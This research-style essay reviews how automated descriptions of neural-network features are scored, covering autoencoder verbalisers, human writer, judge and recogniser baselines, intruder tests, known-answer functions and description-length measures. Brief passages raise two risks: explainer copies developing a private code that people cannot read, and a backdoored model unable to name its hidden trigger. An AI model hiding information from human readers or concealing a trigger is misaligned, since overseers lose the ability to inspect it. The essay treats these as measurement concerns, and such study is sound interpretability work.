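Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets, and both copies learn to translate between these summaries and the corresponding activations. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the vector, while the reconstructor trains on those descriptions. The score is the explained variance, which researchers also use to measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations. It was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of the second.

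A high score shows that the description gives this particular reader a lot of information about the vector, but a person might not be able to get the same information from it. The two copies can, in principle, develop a private code. In early runs without the first stage, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Rewriting the descriptions for coherence or cutting them to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but these changes also remove content.

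The score also doesn't guarantee that a description is true. The verbaliser often made false claims about the text, and the rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such a claim can still help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

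There is causal evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. In only about half of the attempts, the model then used "mouse" or "house" instead.

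The results across models show how hard a size trend is to interpret. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had lower explained variance throughout training than those for two of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5. Yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the three autoencoders had different training budgets and settings. Still, someone who saw only the reconstruction scores would have concluded that Opus was the hardest to describe, even though the other tests might have suggested the opposite.

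Explained variance counts all variation in the activations equally, whether or not the model uses it. In the experiment with planted features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but missed most of the features. A description could also account for 70% of the variance and omit what a researcher most needs to know. If the reader is a larger copy, it may infer more from the same words, so the score can rise with model size even if the descriptions are no better.

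In one of the tests, a classification task, training raised the accuracy for Opus only from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may not be in the activation, that the test may be noisy, or that even a perfect verbaliser would find the information hard to put into words.

They also raise the possibility that a model contains information it can't verbalise at all. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to name the trigger, although other techniques can detect it. If the trigger were a single word, a short description would exist, but an explainer made from the model itself would still fail to write it.

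## Human baselines and tests without written descriptions

If a person succeeds where the tools failed, the task was possible. Researchers have given people three roles in interpretability tests, and each measures a different part of a low score.

| Role | What the person does | What to compare | What a better human result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Reads activating examples and describes the feature | The person's description and the explainer's, under the same judge | There is an explainer gap |
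| Judge | Reads the explainer's description and predicts where the feature fires | The person's accuracy and the model judge's, on the same items | There is a judge gap |
| Recogniser | Sees only examples and picks out the one that doesn't belong | Recognition and description scores for the same features | The feature has a pattern that the words failed to convey |

These comparisons give rough estimates of the gaps. The best possible description may be better than anything a person writes, so comparing the explainer with a human writer gives only a lower bound on the explainer gap. A human judge also differs from the ideal judge defined earlier, because people guess what a vague description was supposed to mean.

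### People as writers

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations of neurons than people did. Some of that year's low scores were therefore due to the explainer.

In a newer comparison, however, a model's descriptions scored higher than a human expert's. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked four experts to describe neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, then chose the highest scorer, a coauthor of the paper, to describe 100 neurons. This expert saw the same activating texts as the explainer model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, could test each description on the simulator and revise it, and spent about 3.6 minutes per neuron. The explainer wrote 25 descriptions of each neuron, and the researchers used the simulator to pick the best. On new texts, the explainer's descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the expert's.

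The comparison favoured the explainer in two ways. Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned the simulator on descriptions from a similar explainer. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the explainer's lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04 (0.38 against 0.34). The explainer also had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert averaged three.

The number of descriptions tried per neuron can greatly affect the result. For one neuron, five descriptions from the same explainer scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. Only the highest-scoring one identified word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A random draw of three of the five would miss it 40% of the time.

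The expert and the explainer tended to get low scores on the same neurons. This could mean that some neurons are harder to describe, but the same simulator scored both sets of descriptions, so its weaknesses could also have caused the low scores.

EleutherAI found that language models describe SAE latents about as well as people do, so matching a person is no longer good evidence that an explainer has found the best description. If neither does well on a large model's features, both may have missed something.

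### People as judges

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had 16 people describe two SAE latents from a vision model and then predict how strongly each part of some new images would activate them. A Gemma language model did the same tasks using written captions instead of the images. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.66 for a latent about branches and 0.88 for one about water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63.

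Most participants had correctly named branches and water, so they mainly had trouble applying the description. They also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for the water latent. Seven of the 16 recognised all or nearly all of the images in which the latent was inactive, and these seven had written more detailed descriptions than the rest. The study shows that human judgements aren't automatically a good reference, but it covered only two latents, too few to show that models are generally better at this than people.

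People may be especially poor at judging a feature's effect on the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B. Their ratings mostly matched the automated tests' ranking of the description methods. But descriptions based on the tokens a latent promotes did slightly worse than expected when the students judged them against the model's output. The paper suggests that people struggle to notice subtle changes across several texts. In a separate test, a language model did better than the annotators.

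Human judgements can be cheap. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of descriptions of vision neurons, each task took a rater about 15 seconds and cost six cents, including the platform's fee. At that rate, a thousand judgements would cost $60, though long or technical texts would take more time. According to the paper, crowdsourced evaluations are often noisy and usually cover only the inputs that activate a feature most. Researchers can also use human labels to correct a model judge's scores. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tests how well people understand a description by asking them to write phrases that fit it.

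### The two-choice task

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, is the largest study of how well people recognise what activates a unit in a vision model. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images they thought would activate it more, without having to describe the pattern in words. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

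More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models, which ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million (ConvNeXt-B). People were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models weren't statistically significant. Training on 400 million images instead of about a million also made little difference.

These results came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were among the most and least activating in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme images on two models. Accuracy dropped sharply even when they moved only to the 99th percentile of activation. When the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit, accuracy fell nearly to chance. Units that were easy to recognise in the original task didn't necessarily stay easy.

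Therefore, people had learned what a unit's strongest activations looked like, but not much about its behaviour in general. Both models in the harder experiment were versions of ResNet-50, so we don't know whether larger models would do worse on harder items.

People can also do this task by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry little information about the unit. People should then have scored about 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They could still rule out the new image that resembled the least activating images and choose the other one.

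ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the original study, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 looks more interpretable when each model is compared with its own baseline. Colin and colleagues calculate that ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. A human test therefore needs a control without useful examples for each subject model, just as an automated score needs to beat rules that ignore the description.

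Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that people couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong image. In one, people clicked on the part of a new image where they expected an SAE latent to fire. In the other, they described the latent in words. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. Only one pair of models differed mainly in size. The larger one scored higher on the clicking task (86 against 80.3, with chance at 50), and people's descriptions of its latents agreed with one another slightly more.

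Four models trained on broader data or without labels scored lower on both tasks than a conventionally trained model of similar size. The kind of training can therefore make features harder for people to understand, even in models of similar size. Models whose features were easier to recognise also tended to have features that were easier to put into words, with a correlation of 0.84 between clicking accuracy and how well the descriptions fitted the images.

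People's confidence did not reliably show whether they had understood a feature. They were most confident about the latents of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task. Asking people whether a feature makes sense to them therefore can't replace testing their predictions.

### The intruder test

For language models, the closest equivalent is the intruder test of Paulo and Belrose. The participant sees five texts of 32 tokens each and tries to pick out the intruder. Four of the texts activate the latent, while the intruder activates other latents but not this one. Delimiters mark the active tokens in the four activating texts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

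All four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so weak activations can be tested separately from strong ones.

Paulo and Belrose served as the human participants and tested latents from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. The 65% accuracy mentioned earlier is their average over 56 latents. They reached 78% on the strongest activations and did worse on the weakest, though still well above chance. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents.

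Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and the rank correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.85. It mostly scored lower than people did, so using it alone would have made the latents look less interpretable than they were. Paulo and Belrose later extended the human test to 105 latents and got almost the same results, with 64% accuracy and a rank correlation of 0.83.

Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, which would have made most of the latents look as if they had no pattern. It has about sixty times as many parameters as the subject, so even a much larger language model can fail to recognise the subject's features.

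The human scores for individual latents are rough. Each latent had only 10 to 20 sets of texts, and at 65% accuracy on 15 sets, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. In a smaller comparison of 40 latents, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, but each latent had only three to five sets. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

We also can't assume that people without experience in interpretability would do as well, because the authors knew what kinds of patterns latents tend to have and had chosen the test. Their results are still a useful standard for language models, which had the same task and the same kind of examples.

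### Replacing the recogniser with an embedding model

Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper test that uses an embedding model, a small network that turns each text into a vector so that similar texts get similar vectors. Take N texts that activate a latent, with vectors e₊, and N that don't, with vectors e₋. For a new activating text with vector q₊, compute

Δ₊ = (1/N) [Σ cos(q₊, e₊) − Σ cos(q₊, e₋)]

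where cos is the cosine similarity. A positive value means that the new text is closer to the activating texts than to the silent ones. Doing the same for new silent texts makes it possible to compute an AUC for the latent.

Their first version used a standard embedding model with 22 million parameters, and its scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human intruder scores. The model probably didn't recognize the delimiters as marking active tokens, so it mostly compared whole texts. After they fine-tuned a larger embedding model on this kind of task, the correlation rose to 0.78, slightly above the 0.75 for intruder scores from a language model.

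However, they fine-tuned it on latents that already scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. It may therefore work best on latents that are easy to describe, and less well on those that people can recognise but not put into words. Its scores were also more closely related to fuzzing scores (0.87) than to human recognition. A fall in both embedding and fuzzing scores on a large model is weaker evidence of a missing pattern than a fall in human scores would be.

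### Comparing recognition with description

Suppose the description score is lower for a large model than for a small one. If the intruder score is the same for both, people can still recognise the larger model's features from examples, so the problem is in writing or applying the descriptions. The cause is then the length, explainer or judge gap. If both scores are lower, the pattern itself is harder to recognise or absent.

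The two scores have different chance levels, so it helps to rescale each one:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing then gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1. In this invented example, the fuzzing score falls by the same amount in both versions of the large model:

| | Intruder | Fuzzing | Intruder, rescaled | Fuzzing, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
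| Large model, pattern still recognisable | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Large model, pattern harder to recognise | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When the pattern is still recognisable, people can narrow down the cause by taking on the other two roles: writing new descriptions for the usual judge, or applying the explainer's descriptions themselves. If neither raises the score, the features may take more words to describe than the budget allows.

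Fuzzing is a better comparison for the intruder test than detection is, because fuzzing and the intruder test both mark the active tokens. In Paulo and Belrose's study, human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores. If detection scores fall and intruder scores don't, the reason may just be that detection doesn't mark which tokens are active.

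A high intruder score also doesn't show that people know exactly when a feature fires. With the earlier latent for criminal accusations, someone could easily spot a recipe among four texts about criminal charges without knowing whether the latent also fires on charging a phone. If the larger model's features have finer boundaries, the intruder score could stay high because the intruders are too easy to spot. Choosing intruders that resemble the activating texts would test this.

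The marks may also help participants find the intruder. In the four activating texts they fall on tokens where the latent activates, while in the intruder they may fall on a comma or in the middle of a name. A participant could notice this without recognising what the four texts have in common. To test for this, one could take the four activating texts from four different latents. If people still find the randomly marked text more than 20% of the time, the marks are helping them identify it. Using five texts that don't activate the latent, with random marks on one, isn't enough, because the other four need believable marks.

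Differences in how often features fire can also create a false trend. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the intruder test to a model of protein structure and found almost no clearly interpretable features among those that fire most often. A comparison of two subject models should therefore sample features with similar activation frequencies, or at least report results for rare and common features separately.

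The comparison with null models is still necessary too, because people could easily recognise a random network's token latents.

So far, the evidence covers too few language model sizes to settle the question. Paulo and Belrose's human scores all come from SmolLM2 135M. They also ran the tests on Gemma 2 9B and Pythia 160M with language models as recognisers, but they report how the tests correlate, not whether average recognition rises or falls with size. Intruder scores correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.83 in Gemma and 0.70 in Pythia. This gives no sign that recognition and description scores diverge in the larger model, although the two models had different types of dictionary.

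### When people miss the pattern

A feature may have a simple pattern even if people fail to recognise it, like the latent for multiples of 7. A doctor might recognise the latent for low blood sodium when most other people would not. If a large model has more specialised features, participants without specialist knowledge will do worse on it even if every feature has a short description.

People also get tired or stop paying attention. Of the responses that Zimmermann and colleagues collected, more than 57,000 failed their checks, although about 10,600 of these failed only because someone had taken part more than once. If a study tests the small model first and the large one later, fatigue alone could lower the large model's scores. Mixing features from both models in a random order, without telling participants which model each comes from, prevents this.

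Testing many features is also better than testing a few repeatedly. In a pilot study, Colin and colleagues found that a stable average depended more on the number of features than on the number of trials per feature.

Comparing two models with the intruder test can take far fewer sets of texts if each set tests a different latent. As a rough calculation, suppose that average accuracy is 65% and that the true accuracy of individual latents has a standard deviation of 0.25. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between the models at two standard errors then takes about 730 sets per model with one set per latent, but about 3,500 sets, covering 235 latents, with 15 sets per latent. Repeated trials are still necessary to find out which individual latents people recognise.

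Testing specialists separately can show whether missing knowledge is the problem. Researchers can also give people who fail a candidate description and test them again on new texts. Someone who missed the multiples of 7 can check for them once they know what to look for. If accuracy rises well above that of people who received a description of a different feature, the first group had missed a real pattern. If it doesn't, the description may be wrong, and the feature could still have a pattern that no one has found.

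## Testing on targets of known or measured complexity

Blaming a large model's low scores on the complexity of its features is circular if the scores are the only evidence of that complexity. To avoid this, researchers can build targets whose full description is known in advance, or measure the complexity of real features in a way that doesn't depend on the disputed scores.

### Functions with known answers

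Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built more than 2,000 functions to test tools that describe parts of neural networks. The tool can run a function on any input and see the output, but it can't see the code. (Korznikov and colleagues planted known features to test SAEs. Here the known functions test the explainer.)

The simplest functions perform one operation, such as reversing a word. Combining operations makes a function harder. For example, one function reverses a word and then replaces each "a" with "b", so "apple" becomes "elppb". Some numeric functions add random noise to the output. Other functions have a corrupted region, where the usual rule stops working. For example, a function may give the capital of every country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined".

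Another group of functions imitates neurons that respond to a topic. Each function uses a language model, Vicuna-13B, to classify whether a word belongs to a topic such as road transport, and returns the model's probability for "yes". Sixty of these functions respond to either of two unrelated topics, as a polysemantic neuron might.

The best tool, an agent based on GPT-4 that designed its own experiments, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately and usually did worse on complex functions than on simple ones. Its success rate also depended on the test. For string functions, a judge using the agent's verbal descriptions picked the right input-output pair from three in 82% of cases, where guessing gives 33%, but the code the agent wrote for the same functions was right in only 23% of cases.

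When the answer is known, we can also see where a description went wrong. One numeric function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. The agent tried every integer from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but it wrote that the drop happens between −6 and 0. The agent had enough evidence to locate the drop, so this error belongs to the explainer gap.

Some functions were hard despite being simple, because the agent tended to start with common words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids. Its success rate on topics rose from 56% to 89% when Schwettmann and colleagues gave it ten starting words, two of them on topic. "Arachnids" is a one-word description, but the topic is rare, and rarity can look like complexity unless the test set varies the two separately.

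### Results with newer models

GPT-4's scores are now out of date, but later tests on similar problems still show an effect of difficulty. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models to work out 96 hidden systems, including ciphers, logic circuits and game strategies. The researchers ranked the systems by difficulty. An easy cipher, for example, leaves the letter frequencies of the text unchanged. OpenAI's o3, the best model, scored above 70% on most of the easy systems and below 40% on some of the hard ones.

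The most recent test uses computer hardware, which is a looser analogy but has a natural measure of size. Gou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChiProgramBench*, let agents send signals to 18 hidden circuits and then asked for a working replacement. The reward depends on correct behaviour and, if every test passes, on efficiency as well. I grouped the published rewards by the number of logic cells in the reference circuit, for the setting in which agents weren't told what the circuit does:

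| Cells in the circuit | Number of circuits | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30,000 | 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 30,000 to 100,000 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Over 170,000 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Even the strong models of late 2026 do much worse on the largest circuits, but size doesn't fully explain their low scores. Both models scored 0.10 or less on a motor controller with only 25,000 cells. Telling the agents the circuit's purpose and the role of each pin helped only a little, raising the average share of correct behaviour across all six models in the study from 28.3% to 31.8%.

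In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers that follow known programs, such as computing the running share of "x" in a sequence. The agents had to explain each component and the overall task. The best result for explaining the overall task was 83%, but the best average quality of the component descriptions was only 0.59 out of 1.

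The ranking of the agents changed on a real model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had described the built circuits best, but on a ten-component circuit for addition in Llama 3 8B, it described one component correctly and seven wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and the other two partly right. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but the reversal suggests that success on built targets may not carry over to real ones.

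Testing on real circuits that people have already explained creates two other problems, which newly built targets avoid. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits. The agent seemed competitive, but the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised the published answer for at least one circuit. The published answers weren't always reliable either. One attention head in Pythia 160M was labelled a "previous-token head", but it gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of 150 test texts.

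### Calibrating a pipeline

To calibrate an interpretability pipeline, one can write rules for artificial features that fire on ordinary text, with one condition, two conditions and so on. The rule decides which texts activate the feature, and the usual explainer and judge do the rest. Each feature then gets two scores, one for the explainer's description and one for the true rule. Here is an invented result:

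| Conditions in the rule | Judge given the true rule | Judge given the explainer's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The target in every row has a complete description, so the whole shortfall comes from the method. The middle column shows the part due to the judge, and the difference between the columns is roughly the part due to the explainer. With four conditions, the judge accounts for 0.18 of the shortfall and the explainer for roughly another 0.22.

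Now suppose that a large model's features have about three conditions each, by some independent measure, and score 0.72 on average. This pipeline gives the same score to features that one sentence describes completely, so the score is no reason to think that the large model's features resist description. If they score 0.60 instead, they have some difficulty that the artificial features lack. They may have vague boundaries, for example, or the SAE may have split them badly. (One can also use the number of conditions to group features in a crossed experiment.)

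The artificial features should resemble real ones in how often they fire and how many tokens they cover. They can't resemble real features in every way, because each one is built from a description, which excludes features that are impossible to describe.

### Whether the metric notices a worse description

A calibration curve may be flat because the pipeline copes well with complexity, or because the metric can't detect the mistakes that complexity causes. The label tests of Oikarinen and colleagues help to tell these apart. Each test damages a correct list of labels, which marks m of n inputs as examples of the concept:

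- The missing-labels test removes each of the m labels with probability 1/2, like a description that is too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds a label to each other input with probability m/(n − m). This doubles the number of labels on average, like a description that is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues count a drop in the score only if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a metric passes if it drops in more than 90% of cases. They also ran the tests on idealised neurons, which gave similar results. The table has the results for real units in vision and language models:

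| Metric | Drops when labels are missing | Drops when there are extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fails |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random texts | 88% | 60% | Fails |
| Correlation, unbiased sample | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Passes |

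F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). It passes where balanced accuracy fails because the two treat rare features differently. Suppose a feature fires on a share f of all inputs, and a perfect description of it is altered to label twice as many inputs as positive. Recall stays at 1 and precision falls to 0.5, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 however rare the feature is. Balanced accuracy falls by only f/(2(1 − f)), which is 0.056 if the feature fires on a tenth of inputs. SAE latents are usually rare, and for the earlier one that fired in 10 texts out of 10,000, the drop is 0.0005, which is too small to count.

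The two tests correspond to two kinds of complexity. A description is too broad if it says a feature fires on "charge" but leaves out that it does so only in legal contexts, and too narrow if it gives only one of a feature's two meanings. If a larger model's features differ mainly in having more conditions, detection with randomly chosen texts on which the feature doesn't fire could miss much of the change, so a fall in detection scores would be more likely to have another cause.

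Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on units whose function is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairs above the others, where 1 is perfect. Correlation on an unbiased sample scored highest at 0.88, followed by balanced accuracy at 0.80 and top-and-random correlation at 0.66. Passing both tests is necessary but doesn't prove that a metric is good.

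The missing-labels and extra-labels tests treat each label as present or absent, so they measure little about strength of activation. Zhang and Wang tested this with 80 artificial features that have a high, a middle and a zero level. Each feature had a correct description and one that swapped the high and middle levels. Their own ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, and a test that predicts activation as one of a few levels did so for 67. The tests with yes-or-no answers did so for at most 22, because both descriptions give the same yes-or-no answers. A pipeline can therefore lose graded behaviour without any change in its detection score.

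### Semantic regexes

For real features, nobody has the true rule. *Semantic Regexes* introduces a restricted language for describing them, loosely based on the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. It has three primitives, which match text, and several modifiers, which restrict or combine them:

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | Matches an exact string | "color" |
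| Lexeme | Matches any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Matches any member of a category | "red", "blue" |
| Context | Limits a match to one subject | "left" in politics |
| Sequence | Requires one part after another | A political title, then a last name |
| Alternation | Accepts either of two parts | "and" or "or" |
| Optional part | Accepts text with or without a part | "a", perhaps a colour, then a flower |

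The explainer, GPT-4o-mini, learned the semantic regex language from a short definition and a few examples. Its regexes were about as accurate as ordinary English descriptions on features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 for descriptions from a common prompt. But a different prompt produced English descriptions with a median of 55 characters, so wordiness accounts for much of the difference, rather than English itself.

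The number of parts in a semantic regex is a rough measure of complexity. Across 1,000 features per layer, the average number of parts rose from early to late layers in both models. Single-primitive descriptions and lexemes became less common, and fields became more common.

The scores by depth contrast with this trend. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents score lowest in the first few layers and about the same in all later ones. The two studies used different dictionaries, but together they suggest that features can become somewhat more complex without getting lower scores, so complexity alone may be a poor explanation for a steep fall in scores with model size.

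*Semantic Regexes* also includes a study in which 24 AI experts read descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one similar phrase that shouldn't. Their score was how much more strongly the feature responded to their best activating phrase than to the similar one. People did as well or better with semantic regexes than with ordinary descriptions on 9 of the 12 features. One participant read an ordinary description of a feature for times followed by "p.m.", took it to mean any time in the evening, and left out "p.m." But the regex for days of the week was too short to be useful. Many people wrote just "Monday", while the feature responds more strongly to days within full sentences. All 12 features already had accurate descriptions of both kinds, so the study tests readability and doesn't cover features that are hard to describe.

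Counting parts has two weaknesses as a measure of complexity. First, an explainer that misses a condition writes a shorter regex, so its failures make features look simpler. It is therefore better to measure complexity with a stronger explainer than the one that produced the disputed scores. Second, a field can contain any category, so "colours" and "symptoms of low blood sodium" both count as one part.

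The count for a single feature is also unreliable, so averages over many features are safer. When the explainer was given different samples of the same feature's activating texts, it wrote an identical regex only 33.6% of the time, though ordinary descriptions were identical less often (12.2% and 0% for the two prompts).

### Description length and the budget curve

A more direct measure is the number of words it takes to reach a given score. For a feature and a target score s, let

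L(s) = the length of the shortest description that scores at least s

In practice one asks for the best description at several budgets and plots the scores. These are invented scores for three features:

| Budget in words | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Feature B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Feature C | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

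Features A and B both reach 0.85, A with 10 words and B with 60. Someone who tested only 20-word descriptions would score B 0.19 below A and might call B uninterpretable. If a small model's features are mostly like A and a large model's are mostly like B, scores will fall with model size at 20 words but not at 100. Feature C's score doesn't improve with longer descriptions, so the explainer or judge may be too weak, or the feature may have no pattern.

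Van der Ben and colleagues came closest to such a comparison between model sizes in a side experiment that limited descriptions to ten words. Simulation scores fell for Apertus 8B but hardly changed for Pythia 160M, as we would expect if the larger model's features needed more words. (The paper is inconsistent about whether detection scores also fell.) This evidence is weak because the two models also differ in training data and dictionary size, and the same study found that simulation scores vary greatly between random draws.

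Zhang and Wang's experiment with three budgets shows that a larger budget doesn't always help where scores are low. The latents with the largest share of total activation scored 4.5 points below the rest with a 15-word instruction and 4.8 points below with a 60-word one. Since the explainer left much of the larger budget unused, a full 60-word description might still help. A budget curve should therefore use the actual length of the descriptions, and the explainer should have several attempts at each length. Longer descriptions also need to contain more information, not just more words. The same GPT-2 and Gemma features got descriptions of 55 or 139 characters depending on the prompt, so length can change without any change in the features.

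### Concepts without a word

Some features may need a long description only because nobody has named the concept. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* proposes coining words for such concepts, which shortens the descriptions, but people still have to learn the words.

Suppose a concept takes 60 words to explain and occurs in the descriptions of 30 features. Spelling it out each time takes 1,800 words, while defining a new word once and using it 30 times takes 90. If the concept occurs in only one description, the new word saves nothing, because the reader has to learn the 60-word definition to understand the one-word description. A fair measure of description length includes the length of each definition, divided among the features that use it.

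If no definition works, people could learn the word from examples, as children learn "red". Asking them to apply it to new texts would test whether they have learned it. This resembles the intruder test, but people can also apply the word to other features and combine it with words they already know.

Coining words also makes it easy to cheat. If every feature gets its own word, every description is one word long and the measure of complexity is useless. Comparisons between models therefore need a fixed vocabulary or a penalty for each word added to it.

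### How complexity depends on the language

The vocabulary problem is part of a more general objection that things are simple or complex only relative to a language. A feature that fires on references to the day after tomorrow takes four words to name in English but one in German, "übermorgen". In *Semantic Regexes*, a latent for criminal accusations could be described as a single field or as the lexemes "charge" and "indict" in a legal context, with no change to the network.

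Mathematics gives some reassurance. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths K₁(x) and K₂(x) of the shortest programs that produce x satisfy

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. The reason is that one can always put a translator in front of a program, and c is the length of the translator. However, a translator may be thousands of words long, so the theorem is no help in deciding whether a 10-word feature is really simpler than a 60-word one.

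The choice of language matters most when the language suits one subject model better than another. The primitives of semantic regexes were chosen by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia until no new patterns turned up. If those features came mostly from smaller models, a larger model could have features that the language describes awkwardly. Its regexes would then be longer as much because of the language as because of the model.

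A partial answer is to use several measures that are unlikely to share a bias. Two options are the number of parts in a semantic regex and the number of words a description needs to reach a fixed score. *Beyond Top Activations* counts the distinct concepts in a description, and token entropy can be computed without one. These measures can disagree about a single feature. A latent that fires on "charge" only in legal contexts has almost no token entropy, but its regex needs a symbol and a context. A latent that fires on every colour word has high token entropy, though a regex with a single field describes it.

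If all the measures rise from the small model to the large one, a quirk of the description language is a less likely explanation. If only the regexes get longer, the first thing to check is whether the regex language lacks a primitive needed to describe the large model's features.

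## A crossed experiment that separates the explanations

Most of the checks so far change one part of the pipeline and keep the rest fixed. That can mislead when the parts interact, as they did when Zhang and Wang replaced the explainer and the judge separately and then together. A crossed experiment avoids this problem by scoring every feature with every combination of tools, for subject models of several sizes. The scores then show whether better tools help larger models more than smaller ones.

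### The closest existing experiment

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, scored SAE latents from eight subject models with two language models, Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B. Each wrote descriptions for the other to judge. The judge had to predict from a description whether the latent fired in a short excerpt, and the score was the AUC. Silent texts came in two kinds: random ones, and hard ones in which a latent with a similar direction fired. These are the results for 100 random latents per model, for the five subjects that come from families with more than one size:

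| Subject | Random texts, Qwen explains | Random texts, Mistral explains | Hard texts, Qwen explains | Hard texts, Mistral explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.723 | 0.704 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.773 | 0.734 | 0.668 | 0.665 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.786 | 0.708 | 0.705 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.777 | 0.675 | 0.675 |

Within Pythia, scores rise with model size in every column. Between the two Gemma models, scores barely change on random texts but fall by about 0.03 on hard ones, whichever model wrote the descriptions. That fall may be noise, because when Delisle and Tan compared two sets of 100 latents from the same subject, their 95% intervals extended about 0.04 or more to each side. The two columns for hard texts use the same latents, so they aren't independent evidence.

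The main limitation for the question of size is that neither model judged its own descriptions. Swapping their roles changes the explainer and the judge at once, so the experiment covers only two of the four possible combinations. The two models are also similar in strength, so we can't tell whether a stronger explainer or judge would have helped the larger subjects more. Van der Ben and colleagues varied more parts of the pipeline, but their variance decomposition has no interaction terms.

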